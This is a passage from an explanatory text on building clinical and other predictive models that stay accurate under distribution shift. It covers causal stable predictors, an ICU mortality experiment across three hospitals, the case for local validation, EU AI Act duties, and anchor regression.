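The paths in the graph determine whether a predictor depends on a changing mechanism. A path is active if it carries information. A path through a common cause or an intermediate variable is active unless the predictor uses that variable as an input. A path through a common effect is active only if the predictor uses the effect, or something downstream of it, as an input. Subbaswamy and colleagues call a link unstable if it may vary between environments, and they prove that a predictor is stable if no active path from its inputs to the outcome contains an unstable link. The outcome's own mechanism must also stay the same.

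In the aspirin example, the link from smoking to aspirin is unstable. A model that uses aspirin as an input relies on the path from aspirin back to smoking and on to cancer. A model that uses only chest pain has the same problem, because chest pain depends on aspirin. If we can only choose which inputs to use, the only stable prediction is therefore the overall cancer rate of 10%.

Choosing inputs, or conditioning, is the crudest of three operations for cutting an unstable link. It needs only ordinary training data, but it removes whole variables, including any reliable information they carry. Intervening, as in the formula above, keeps a variable's effects but deletes all the links into it, including reliable ones. Developers must also know enough of the causal graph to establish that the training data determine the resulting prediction. If there are hidden common causes, the data may not.

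Computing a counterfactual can remove a single link. Suppose an outcome affects a test result through an unstable link, and the two also share a hidden cause whose influence is stable. Intervening on the test result would discard both connections. The counterfactual is the value the test result would have had if the outcome had taken a fixed reference value, and it keeps the information from the hidden cause. But computing it requires assumptions about the form of the equations, for example that they are linear. Even then, it may be impossible to compute, since the outcome is unknown at prediction time.

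A simulation in *I-SPEC* shows how much accuracy the finer operations can preserve. The outcome $Y$ has a stable cause, $X_3$. It also shares a hidden cause with $X_1$, and the strength of the hidden cause's effect on $X_1$ varies between environments. Another variable is $X_2 = 0.2Y - X_1 + \text{noise}$. Using $X_2$ directly would bring in the unstable link through $X_1$, so a stable predictor that conditions on observed variables can use only $X_3$. Its expected squared error is 0.26 under the simulation's equations. But adding $X_1$ to $X_2$ cancels the influence of $X_1$ and leaves $0.2Y$ plus noise. A predictor that uses this sum together with $X_3$ has an error of about 0.13 in every environment. This works only if the coefficient of $X_1$, which Subbaswamy and Saria estimated from the training data, stays the same across environments.

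Intervening can do whatever conditioning can, and counterfactuals can do whatever intervening can. Failing to find a stable set of inputs therefore doesn't prove that no stable predictor exists.

### Learning the graph and declaring the list

Few people could draw a correct causal graph for all the variables in an intensive-care record, so I-SPEC learns a partial one. It pools the data from several hospitals and adds the hospital's identity as a variable. An established algorithm called FCI then tests statistically whether pairs of variables are independent when others are held fixed. If a test indicates that two variables are, FCI removes the link between them. It then uses rules to work out the directions of the remaining links where it can. Subbaswamy and Saria add the constraint that no patient variable can cause the hospital's identity.

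The result is a partial ancestral graph. A one-way arrow means one variable causes the other, directly or through variables outside the data. A double-headed arrow means neither variable causes the other and they share a hidden cause. A small circle at the end of a link means the data don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. The method assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out.

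The developers then list the mechanisms that may shift. The graph shows which variables the hospital's identity may directly affect. The developers can list the mechanisms for all of these variables or only those whose changes they want the predictions to ignore. If they have data from just one hospital, the graph doesn't show this, and they have to choose the whole list from their own knowledge.

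Finally, a program goes through the possible sets of features. For each set, it checks whether the prediction under an intervention on the listed variables can be computed from the training data, despite what the partial graph leaves undetermined. Among the predictors that pass, it picks the one that does best on held-out data. Under the same assumptions, this search can find every stable predictor that choosing inputs would find, and some that choosing inputs would miss. It takes a lot of computation, because 18 features have 262,144 possible sets and each additional feature doubles the number.

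### The experiment in three hospitals

Subbaswamy and Saria tried the procedure on 24,787 intensive-care patients admitted to three hospitals in one network between early 2016 and early 2018. The task was to predict death in hospital from data on the first 24 hours of intensive care. Hospital 1 had 16,608 patients and a death rate of 7%, Hospital 2 had 5,621 and a rate of 10%, and Hospital 3 had 2,558 and a rate of 12%.

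Seventeen features came from an established severity score. They were 12 physiological measurements, age, three chronic diseases and the type of admission (scheduled surgery, unscheduled surgery or medical). The researchers made up an eighteenth, the time of day of laboratory tests, to create a known shift. In Hospital 1 they assigned morning tests to 65% of the patients who died and 40% of the survivors. In Hospital 3 they swapped the two figures, and in Hospital 2 they used 50% for both groups.

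The performance measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Laboratory timing alone, with morning tests treated as a sign of danger, has an AUROC of 0.625 in Hospital 1, 0.5 in Hospital 2 and 0.375 in Hospital 3. A model that learned this pattern in Hospital 1 would therefore rely on an association that is reversed in Hospital 3.

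The learned graph showed 12 variables that the choice of hospital might directly affect. The researchers put two on their list, laboratory timing and admission type. They compared the resulting predictor with one that ignored all shifts and one that guarded against all 12. Each was a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted features to give a probability. They trained each one at Hospital 1 and repeated the whole exercise on 100 random splits of the data. The medians were:

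| Predictor | Features used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all shifts | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Guards against every detected shift | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Guards against shifts in laboratory timing and admission type | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The predictor that guarded against every shift performed steadily across the three hospitals, but it scored lower in each of them than the predictor that ignored shifts. Its worst score was 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the other. Guarding against every shift would improve performance only under much larger changes than these hospitals showed, and such changes might never occur.

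The selective predictor had the best worst result, 0.82, but its lead over the careless one was small. It gained 0.01 in Hospital 2 and 0.02 in Hospital 3 and gave up 0.05 in Hospital 1, which had two thirds of the patients. Someone who cared only about Hospital 1 would have no reason to choose it, as long as the habits there stayed the same. (How large a change has to be before stability pays is a question for the next section.)

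The more stable predictors also depended less on where they were trained. The researchers trained pairs of models at different hospitals and measured the correlation between their rankings of the same patients, where 1 means identical rankings. The median correlation was 0.82 for the predictor that ignored shifts, 0.86 for the selective one and 0.90 for the one that guarded against all of them. For the predictor that ignored shifts, the correlation fell as low as 0.34. At that level, whether a patient counted as high-risk would depend heavily on which hospital supplied the training data.

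### Which differences should move a risk score

The researchers listed two of the 12 variables, based on what they judged a risk score is for. They reasoned that a patient's predicted risk should reflect differences in treatment, which matter clinically, but not administrative policy, such as when nurses draw blood. They left bicarbonate, a measure of the blood's acid balance, off the list because it may differ between hospitals as a result of differences in treatment.

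No one could have made this choice from statistics alone. In the graph, the hospital may affect both laboratory timing and bicarbonate, and each shares a hidden common cause with death. People have to distinguish the two using what they know about hospitals and what they want from the score.

Admission type is a harder case than laboratory timing. Subbaswamy and Saria attribute the link between admission type and death to the condition that brought the patient in, which does affect the risk of dying. Removing admission type therefore protects against differences in policy but also discards real information about illness, so a surgeon might reasonably want to keep it in the model.

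Leaving a mechanism off the list also doesn't mean that the model will respond to it correctly, because an invariance specification controls only what a prediction ignores. Suppose a new hospital gives infusions that raise patients' bicarbonate without curing the kidney problem that lowered it. A model trained elsewhere would predict a lower risk from the higher bicarbonate, although the patients are as ill as before. The researchers wanted the score to respond to treatment, but this response would be wrong. To respond correctly, the model would need data on the new treatment or an assumption about its effect.

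### A planted shift and a pooled graph

The experiment tests only part of the procedure, because the researchers created the change in laboratory timing themselves and so knew to list it. They had good reason to worry about such variables, because other studies had found that test orders predict how patients fare. But the experiment doesn't measure how often a team would name the right shift when nobody had introduced it deliberately.

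The graph was also based on more data than a developer would have in practice. The predictors in the table were trained on Hospital 1 alone, but the algorithm learned the graph from the pooled data of all three hospitals, including the two that served as new environments. This allowed it to detect that laboratory timing differed between them. A developer who sells a model to a fourth hospital doesn't have that hospital's data. If all the training hospitals share a practice, the algorithm can't detect from their data that the practice could differ elsewhere.

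The learned graph was wrong about the only link whose origin the researchers knew. The simulation chose each patient's laboratory time with a probability that depended on whether the patient died, so death was a cause of laboratory time in these data. The graph joined the two with a double-headed arrow, which rules out death as a cause. The mistake did no harm here because laboratory time should be left out under either version of the link. With other variables, a wrong arrow could lead to including an unstable feature or excluding a useful one.

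If the graph is right and the list is complete, no change in the listed mechanisms, however large, can alter the relationship that the predictor uses, though a change in an unlisted mechanism still can.

AUROC also tests only part of the guarantee, because it measures how a model ranks patients. Doubling every predicted risk wouldn't change it. Doctors who act when a risk passes some threshold need the predicted risks to be accurate, a property called calibration. Death was almost twice as common in Hospital 3 as in Hospital 1, and neither AUROC nor the rank correlations would show whether the model's risks were too low there.

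### The case for testing in each hospital instead

Some clinical researchers doubt that a model should have to work everywhere. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue that demanding universal rules often produces systems that are mediocre at many sites when they could have been good at one. They imagine a model that predicts a contagious bowel infection at hospital A, which has a programme to control antibiotic use. The model fails at hospital B, which has no such programme. They see no reason for hospital A to stop using it, but the hospital's staff should know that the model depends on the programme, so that they update it if the programme ends.

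They also point out that local practice often predicts outcomes well. Their point is especially strong in intensive care, where many patients die after doctors and families decide to stop treatment. A model of hospital deaths therefore largely predicts those decisions, which depend on patients' wishes and local custom. This makes it hard to separate administrative habits from clinical facts, because a hospital's custom about when to stop treatment directly affects who dies. An invariance specification could treat that custom as either one, but the developers would first have to decide whether the score should measure how ill a patient is or how likely the patient is to die in that hospital.

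Youssef, Pencina and colleagues write in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They propose that each hospital test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The hospital would first test the model on its historical records, then run it in silent mode, recording the predictions without showing them to doctors. It would adjust the model to the local data before the model influences anyone's care.

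The evidence that performance varies between groups of patients is strong. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. For a new group, the expected range was 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths. The model might therefore predict more than four times the actual number of deaths in one place and about half the actual number in another.

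Changes over time can be just as large, and they can be easy to miss when a model still ranks patients well. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. But its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so by the end it was predicting almost three times as many deaths as occurred.

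Van Calster and colleagues also give an example that supports the worry behind I-SPEC. A network for detecting hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture cases with other cases matched on age, pain and similar patient variables, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner, the priority of the order and other hospital variables, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Ordinary testing at the original hospital would have missed this shortcut, since it worked there. But Van Calster and colleagues also suggest that developers consider adding features such as the type of hospital, which is nearly the opposite of removing all influence of local practice.

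Later work mostly supports local testing. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which studies predictions for intensive care, found that simpler models trained only on local data often beat complex models trained elsewhere, and that the simpler models transferred better between hospitals. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the tests to the intended scope of use. A tool for one hospital needs local tests over time and preferably a silent trial, while a tool for many hospitals needs tests across them.

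However, local testing detects a change only after patients have lived or died under it. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At Hospital 3's rate of admissions and deaths, collecting 100 deaths would take about eight months. If the laboratory changed its schedule in the meantime, a model that relied on the schedule would give misleading scores until somebody noticed. A predictor that ignores the schedule avoids this problem from the first day. *From bedside to bench* adds that validating a tool already in use brings further difficulties. Van Calster and colleagues explain one of them, which is that a useful model changes the data used to test it. If doctors save the patients it marks as high-risk, its correct warnings will look like errors.

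A large hospital that can retrain its model and monitor it closely has the least to gain from built-in stability, and in the three-hospital experiment it would have lost the most predictive performance by requiring it. An invariance specification makes more sense for a small hospital with few deaths to learn from, or for a company whose customers may change their practices without telling it. Both still need local tests, because only those protect against changes that nobody listed.

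### Auditing a finished model

Developers can also use a causal graph to find which changes a finished model is sensitive to. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues do this for image-recognition networks in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*. Real cameras produce several kinds of image damage at once. In low light, for instance, a photographer may use a longer exposure and a more sensitive setting, so that motion blur and noise appear together. A common test of these networks adds only one kind of damage at a time.

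In the audit, developers draw a graph of the factors that shape an image and record each factor's value for every test image. They then estimate how much a change in one factor, from $v$ to $v'$, alters a measure of performance $M$:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V = v')] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V = v)]$$

The graph shows which other factors to hold fixed when estimating a factor's effect, so researchers can use ordinary images without retaking any photographs. If the effect is close to zero, the network is robust to that factor.

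To check the estimates, Drenkow and colleagues damaged photographs according to ten random graphs with five factors each. Because they controlled the damage, they could also make each intervention and measure its true effect. The estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average, which is quite good, though the average effect was only about five points. The audit's results also differed from those of the usual tests. Impulse noise by itself lowered the accuracy of the ResNet50 network by 29 points, but by only 7 and 12 points in two of the graphs, where other damage was also present.

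Mistakes in the graph had surprisingly little effect. Deleting up to four links raised the average error by about 0.4 points, and adding up to four raised it by less than 0.05. This is encouraging for anyone who has to guess a graph, but the test changed only the links and kept all the relevant factors in the data. Hospital records rarely include every relevant factor. In the asthma example, the column for intensive care was missing.

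All the images came from simulated conditions, because public photo collections usually lack records of camera settings. The audit also estimates average effects, so a network could pass it and still fail badly under a rare combination of conditions. For a hospital model, the audit might be most useful before anyone writes the list of changes the model must ignore. If laboratory timing had almost no effect on the model's accuracy, guarding against it would hardly be worth the loss of information.

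### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training and testing data for systems it classes as high-risk to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as that purpose requires. Developers must examine the data for biases and gaps, and their data practices must cover their assumptions about what the data represent. The developers of a mortality model trained at Hospital 1 and sold to Hospital 3 would therefore have to justify using data from a hospital with a much lower death rate and different habits.

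Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its environment, and its instructions must state its accuracy. The article doesn't specify which changes a mortality model must withstand or how much accuracy it may lose, so the Act leaves much of that choice to whoever defines the system's intended purpose. Article 15 doesn't require a causal graph either, but an invariance specification could help a developer explain the choice, and repeated local tests could supply evidence of consistency.

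These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary of the EU's 2026 amendments, gives the postponed dates. The rules apply from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates. This is the likely date for most mortality models that guide treatment, since they usually count as medical devices that an outside body must assess. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients.

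Developers who follow an official harmonised standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard for AI, on quality management, while the others were still in development.

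## Bike rentals and hospital data: choosing how large a change to guard against

An invariance specification is the same whether a mechanism changes a little or a lot. In the three-hospital experiment, the predictor that didn't use laboratory timing or admission type did worse at the training hospital and slightly better at the other two. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the mechanisms behind those two variables are likely to change and how bad it would be to misjudge this.

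### When an unstable clue is worth using

A small example shows the trade-off exactly. Let $X$ be a cause of the outcome $Y$, and let $Z$ be a consequence of it:

$$Y = X + U, \qquad Z = kY + V$$

Here $X$, $U$ and $V$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. We could think of $Y$ as how ill a patient is, $X$ as a known cause of the illness, and $Z$ as how many tests the doctors order, compared with the average. Then $k$ is how strongly doctors respond to illness by ordering tests. $k$ is 1 in the training data but may differ between hospitals.

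The best prediction from $X$ alone is $X$ itself, which misses $Y$ by $U$. Its mean squared error is therefore 1 for every $k$, so this is a stable predictor. In training, however, $Z$ misses $Y$ by an independent error of the same size, so averaging $X$ and $Z$ halves the mean squared error to 0.5. If the developers keep using that average in a hospital with another value of $k$, the error becomes

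$$\frac{(1-k)^2 + (2-k)^2 + 1}{4}$$

At $k = -1$, where doctors order fewer tests for sicker patients, this is 3.5. The average of $X$ and $Z$ beats $X$ alone only for $k$ between about 0.38 and 2.62.

So even someone who cares only about worst-case error should use $Z$ if they are sure that $k$ will stay in that interval. If they have to allow for $k = 0$, they should use $X$ alone. At $k = 0$, $Z$ is pure noise and no predictor can have an error below 1, so $X$ alone already has the lowest possible worst-case error.

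People are rarely sure of such limits but may have beliefs about how much $k$ varies. If $k$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $s$, the expected error of the average of $X$ and $Z$ is $0.5 + 0.5s^2$, which is lower than that of $X$ alone when $s$ is below 1. If $k$ is normally distributed and $s$ is 0.8, the expected error is 0.82, compared with 1 for $X$ alone. But the average of $X$ and $Z$ does worse than $X$ alone in about a quarter of environments, and its error is above 3 in about 1%. Two people who agree about $s$ could therefore reasonably choose different predictors if one is more concerned about the bad cases.

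They can also use $Z$ partially. When $s$ is 1, the predictor that uses $Z$ fully and the one that leaves it out both have an expected error of 1, but a predictor that puts three quarters of the weight on $X$ and one quarter on $Z$ has an expected error of 0.75.

| $k$ | $X$ alone | Average of $X$ and $Z$ | Three quarters $X$, one quarter $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
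| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.38 |

A hospital that knew its own $k$ could refit the predictor and get an error of $1/(1+k^2)$. At $k = -1$ that is 0.5, as low as in training, because a reversed habit is just as informative if the hospital knows about the reversal. The stable predictor's error exceeds that of the refitted predictor by the most where the link it ignores is strongest.

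Subbaswamy and colleagues, whose graph of the pneumonia case appeared earlier, prove that this holds more generally for linear models with normally distributed noise. To simulate different beliefs about the size of a shift, they took an unstable coefficient that was 5 in training and drew 1,000 new values from each of a series of increasingly wide normal distributions centred on 5. The unstable predictor had a lower average error than the stable one for standard deviations below 3.1, about two thirds of the distributions they tried, but its worst error was higher in all of them. They also tested a procedure that starts from the stable predictor and adds unstable features back as long as they lower the expected error. Up to a standard deviation of about 3.3, its worst error was as bad as the unstable predictor's, as one would expect from a procedure based only on average error.

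### Bike rentals in four seasons

Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data, 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals over two years. They predicted the square root of the number of rentals from the temperature, the "feels-like" temperature, the humidity and the wind speed. Each season was an environment. They trained on one season at a time, then tested on held-out hours from that season and on all the hours from the other three, and repeated this for 100 random splits of the data.

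The researchers had no causal graph for bike rentals, so they searched the data for features whose relationship with rentals stayed the same across seasons, and found humidity and wind speed. They then trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on these two features and on all four.

| Mean squared error | All four features | Humidity and wind speed |
|---|---|---|
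| Training season (median) | 37 | 41 |
| New seasons (average) | 51 | 58 |
| New seasons (range from best to worst) | 105 | 35 |

The model with all the features was better on average, even in seasons it had not seen. But a squared error can't be negative, so a range of 105 means its worst error was at least 105. The stable model had an average error of 58 and a range of 35, so its worst error was at most about 93. Someone who wanted to minimise the worst error rather than the average would therefore choose the stable model. A rental company that moves its bikes around every day would probably care about the average, because its costs add up over the year. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that guarding against the worst case may make more sense where safety is at stake.

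The comparison probably makes the stable model look slightly better than it is. The search for stable features used held-out data from all four seasons, including those that later served as new environments. A developer with data only from winter could not have run that search.

It is also unclear why the other model sometimes failed so badly. People may respond differently to the same temperature in spring and in autumn, in which case ignoring temperature is a sensible precaution. But a random forest trained in winter also makes predictions for any hotter day as if it were only as warm as the warmest days in its training data. If that caused the failures, adding records from a few warm weeks would help more than discarding temperature, which surely affects whether people cycle.

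### A dial between accuracy and stability

To add up the features with weights between the two extremes, as in the table for $X$ and $Z$, we need a way to set the weights. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) set them with a single number, $\gamma$ (gamma). They wanted to keep some of the accuracy that a fully causal predictor loses when changes are moderate.

The method needs an anchor. This is a variable that the others don't influence, such as the hospital or the year, and that accounts for differences within the training data. When the anchor is a label for the environment, anchor regression chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimise

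$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) \;+\; \gamma \sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2$$

Environment $e$ supplies a share $w_e$ of the data, $\mu_e(b)$ is the average prediction error there, and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ is the variance of the errors around that average. The second sum is large if a model predicts risks that are too high in one hospital and too low in another, and a higher $\gamma$ penalises this sum more heavily. For a numerical anchor, such as the year, the second term is the part of the errors that a linear regression on the anchor can predict.

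Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this penalty has an exact meaning. Assume that linear equations generate the data and that a new environment adds a fixed amount to some of the variables, which then passes through the equations to the others. Write $v$ for the list of these amounts. For any coefficients $b$, the quantity above equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts $v$ in the set

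$$C^\gamma = \big\{v : \; vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top \big\}$$

where $A$ is the anchor and the matrix $M$ records how strongly it moves each variable. The symbol $\preceq$ compares the two sides in every direction. A shift belongs to the set if, in each direction, its square is at most $\gamma$ times the average squared shift that the anchor produced in training. To guard against shifts twice as large as the typical training shift, a decision maker would set $\gamma$ to 4, and for shifts three times as large, to 9.

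Three settings of $\gamma$ give methods that statisticians already used. When $\gamma$ is 0, the method ignores differences in average error between environments and fits only the variation within them. When $\gamma$ is 1, the two sums add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. As $\gamma$ approaches infinity, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. Instrumental variables regression uses only the variation in $X$ that comes from the anchor, and it recovers the causal effect if the anchor affects the outcome only through $X$.

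An example from the paper shows how the choice works out. The anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a hidden variable $H$ affects both the input and the outcome:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

$H$ and the two noise terms are independent, with variance 1. The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1. Minimising the objective gives the coefficient $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$, which falls from 2 towards 1 as $\gamma$ rises. In a new environment, a fixed shift $t$ replaces the anchor, and the mean squared errors are:

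| Shift $t$ | $\gamma = 0$ (coefficient 2) | $\gamma = 1$ (1.67) | $\gamma = 5$ (1.29) | $\gamma \to \infty$ (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 19.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

The coefficient with $\gamma = 5$ gives the lowest worst-case error over shifts up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. The causal coefficient has the same error at every shift, but ordinary least squares is more accurate than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches 2, twice the size of the training shifts. The causal coefficient is more accurate than the $\gamma = 5$ coefficient only beyond a shift of about 3.5.

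A decision maker who finds it hard to name a largest shift could instead say how many bad environments to tolerate. If the inputs, the outcome and the anchor are jointly normal, Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that each $\gamma$ corresponds to minimising a certain percentile of the error across values of the anchor. For the 95th percentile, $\gamma$ is about 3.84. Ordinary least squares minimises the 68th percentile, so a team that uses it is also choosing a percentile, even if it never considers $\gamma$. This interpretation assumes that new values of the anchor come from the same distribution as the training values, which may not hold for a hospital in another country.

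### What the dial assumes about direction

$\gamma$ sets the size of the shifts, while the training data and the choice of anchor determine their directions. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise using location as the anchor for robustness across locations, and the experimental batch for robustness across batches.

If the anchor never moved a variable in some direction, no value of $\gamma$ gives any guarantee against shifts in that direction. For example, if all the training hospitals draw blood in the morning, raising $\gamma$ would not protect the model against a hospital that draws it in the evening. With I-SPEC, a doctor who knows that schedules vary could add laboratory timing to the list by hand.

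The shifts also have to be additions. In the example with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, the change was in $k$, which multiplies the outcome. The theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes the strength of every causal link stays the same. It would cover a hospital where doctors order five more tests for every patient, but not one where they respond more strongly to illness.

Within these limits, anchor regression can handle changes under which a causal predictor does badly. The anchor may affect the outcome or hidden variables directly, which instrumental variables regression does not allow. In another example from the paper, the anchor shifts a hidden variable $H$ that affects both $X$ and $Y$. $H$ could be severity of illness, unrecorded and higher in some hospitals. The causal effect of $X$ is still 1, but the error from predicting with it grows as $5 + 4t^2$. A coefficient of 3 keeps the error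 constant, because it uses $X$ as a measure of the hidden severity as well as a cause. Predicting with the causal effect is worse here than ordinary least squares at every shift, so using only the causes is a poor choice if the likely change is in something that nobody recorded.

The number of variables that change matters too, as well as the size and direction of the changes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that causal coefficients can be the best choice even for modest interventions, if these fix many variables at once. The first example in this section shows why. If a new policy sets the number of tests without regard to how ill the patients are, the link from $Y$ to $Z$ disappears, $k$ becomes 0, and $X$ alone is the best predictor, even if the number of tests barely changes.

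### Nine intensive-care databases

Hospitals are a hard test of the method because they differ in more ways than a linear shift can describe. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied it to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predicted blood levels of creatinine 24 hours ahead and of lactate 4 hours ahead, as well as the related emergencies of acute kidney injury and circulatory failure. The anchor was the database each patient came from.

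They decided in advance that three databases were truly out-of-distribution, and used them only for testing in the main experiments. One came from a Chinese children's hospital, one covered Chinese patients with suspected infections, and one came from a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records. They held out each of the other six in turn and trained on the remaining five. In addition to the linear method, they built a version with boosted decision trees, which can fit curved relationships but aren't covered by the theorem's guarantee.

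For creatinine, values of $\gamma$ above 1 lowered the trees' mean squared error by around 1% in four of the nine databases and by around 3% in the children's hospital. The linear version improved by 1% to 3% in three databases. Not every database showed a gain. The team read these gains off curves of error against $\gamma$, so achieving them depends on picking a good value.

A gain of 1% sounds negligible, so the team also asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. On this scale, the best improvements were considerable. In several databases, a hospital would have needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor model as to match the model with $\gamma = 1$. For the children's hospital, though, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the anchor models for creatinine. A children's hospital that can collect records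 from 100 patients would gain more from that than from tuning $\gamma$ on data from adults.

For five of the six core databases, the data from elsewhere were as useful as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 of its own. Between those two points, the best approach was to start from the outside model and refit it on local data. These results support local adaptation in large hospitals and give smaller ones a rough idea of when outside data are useful.

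The experiment is less encouraging about whether a decision maker could set $\gamma$. The usual automatic method leaves out each training hospital in turn and picks the $\gamma$ whose model best predicts the hospitals left out. This typically chose a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for the six core databases but too small for the three unusual ones. This is expected, because the training hospitals can only show how much they differ from each other.

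The alternative is to use the theorem to set $\gamma$ from beliefs about the size of the shift. But in the linear models, the best $\gamma$ also depended on the ordinary penalty that keeps coefficients small, which has nothing to do with the shift. When the team made that penalty 10 times stronger, the best $\gamma$ fell by a factor of about 10, and they know of no explanation for this. So a doctor who believed that a new hospital might differ twice as much as the training hospitals could not simply set $\gamma$ to 4, the value the theorem gives for a shift of that size.

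The theory also assumes that, apart from the shifts, the outcome is equally hard to predict everywhere. In these data, errors varied between hospitals by much more than the method could change them, so the hospital with the largest error was not necessarily the one with the largest shift. The method also still helped when the anchor was a patient's diagnosis codes. Staff usually assign these at the end of the stay, which violates the assumption that nothing in the system influences the anchor. Londschien and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is widely applicable, but it also suggests that the theorem may not be the main reason the method works here.

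### Rare shifts and wrong guesses about size

A single parameter expands the protected set equally in all directions, which is wasteful when some shifts are common and small and others are rare and large. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the training data, the first input shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10%, the second shifts by 3. Because the rare shifts have little influence on the average, ordinary anchor regression needs a $\gamma$ of at least 10 to cover them. A $\gamma$ that large also guards against shifts of 3 in the first input, which never occur.

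Londschien's solution is to penalise the average squared shift in prediction errors over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the environments instead of over all of them. (CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is a term from finance for such an average over the worst cases.) With $\alpha = 0.1$, a $\gamma$ of 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts. Solving the example gives these mean squared errors:

| Method | Common environments | Rare environments |
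|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The new method is more accurate than ordinary anchor regression in both common and rare environments, although protecting the rare ones still loses some accuracy in the common ones. It also separates shifts from noise. Minimising the largest error would concentrate on hospitals where outcomes are hard for any model to predict, whereas the new method's penalty depends only on how far the average error moves. Its guarantee therefore assumes the average level of noise and doesn't limit the error in a hospital whose patients are unusually unpredictable.

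Another common approach makes no causal assumptions and guards against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a distance large enough to include the realistic shifts may also include ones that could never arise, while a smaller distance may leave out realistic ones. A causal model can exclude the impossible shifts, but learning it usually requires data from several environments.

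Yang and colleagues propose a method for developers who have data from only one environment. They assume that the outcome is a function of its causes plus noise that is independent of that function's value. The causal predictor's typical error is then the same whether it predicts a high value or a low one. Their method reweights the training data by predicted value to create artificial environments, and penalises predictors whose error differs between them. Developers can again adjust the strength of the penalty. On gene-perturbation data, combining this penalty with one learned from real environments gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

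Much depends on this assumption, and as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, data from one environment can't test its causal part. Predictors other than the causal one can also have equal errors. If the noise in the first example is normal, the average of $X$ and $Z$ has the same expected error at every predicted value, just as $X$ alone does, so this check would not reveal that one of them depends on $k$.

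Even when people know the direction of a shift, they can misjudge its size. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares two families of robust methods when this happens and finds that neither is always less sensitive to the shift. Methods that minimise worst-case error are less sensitive if the assumed size is at least as large as the real one. But overestimating the size can increase error when the real shift is small, as the anchor example shows.

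Developers can also start from a finished model and look for the change that would most reduce its performance. *Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) presents a framework in which developers describe a range of plausible shifts and then find the worst one. This may suit decision makers better than choosing $\gamma$, because a doctor can probably judge whether a particular change in test ordering is plausible more easily than whether $\gamma$ should be 4.

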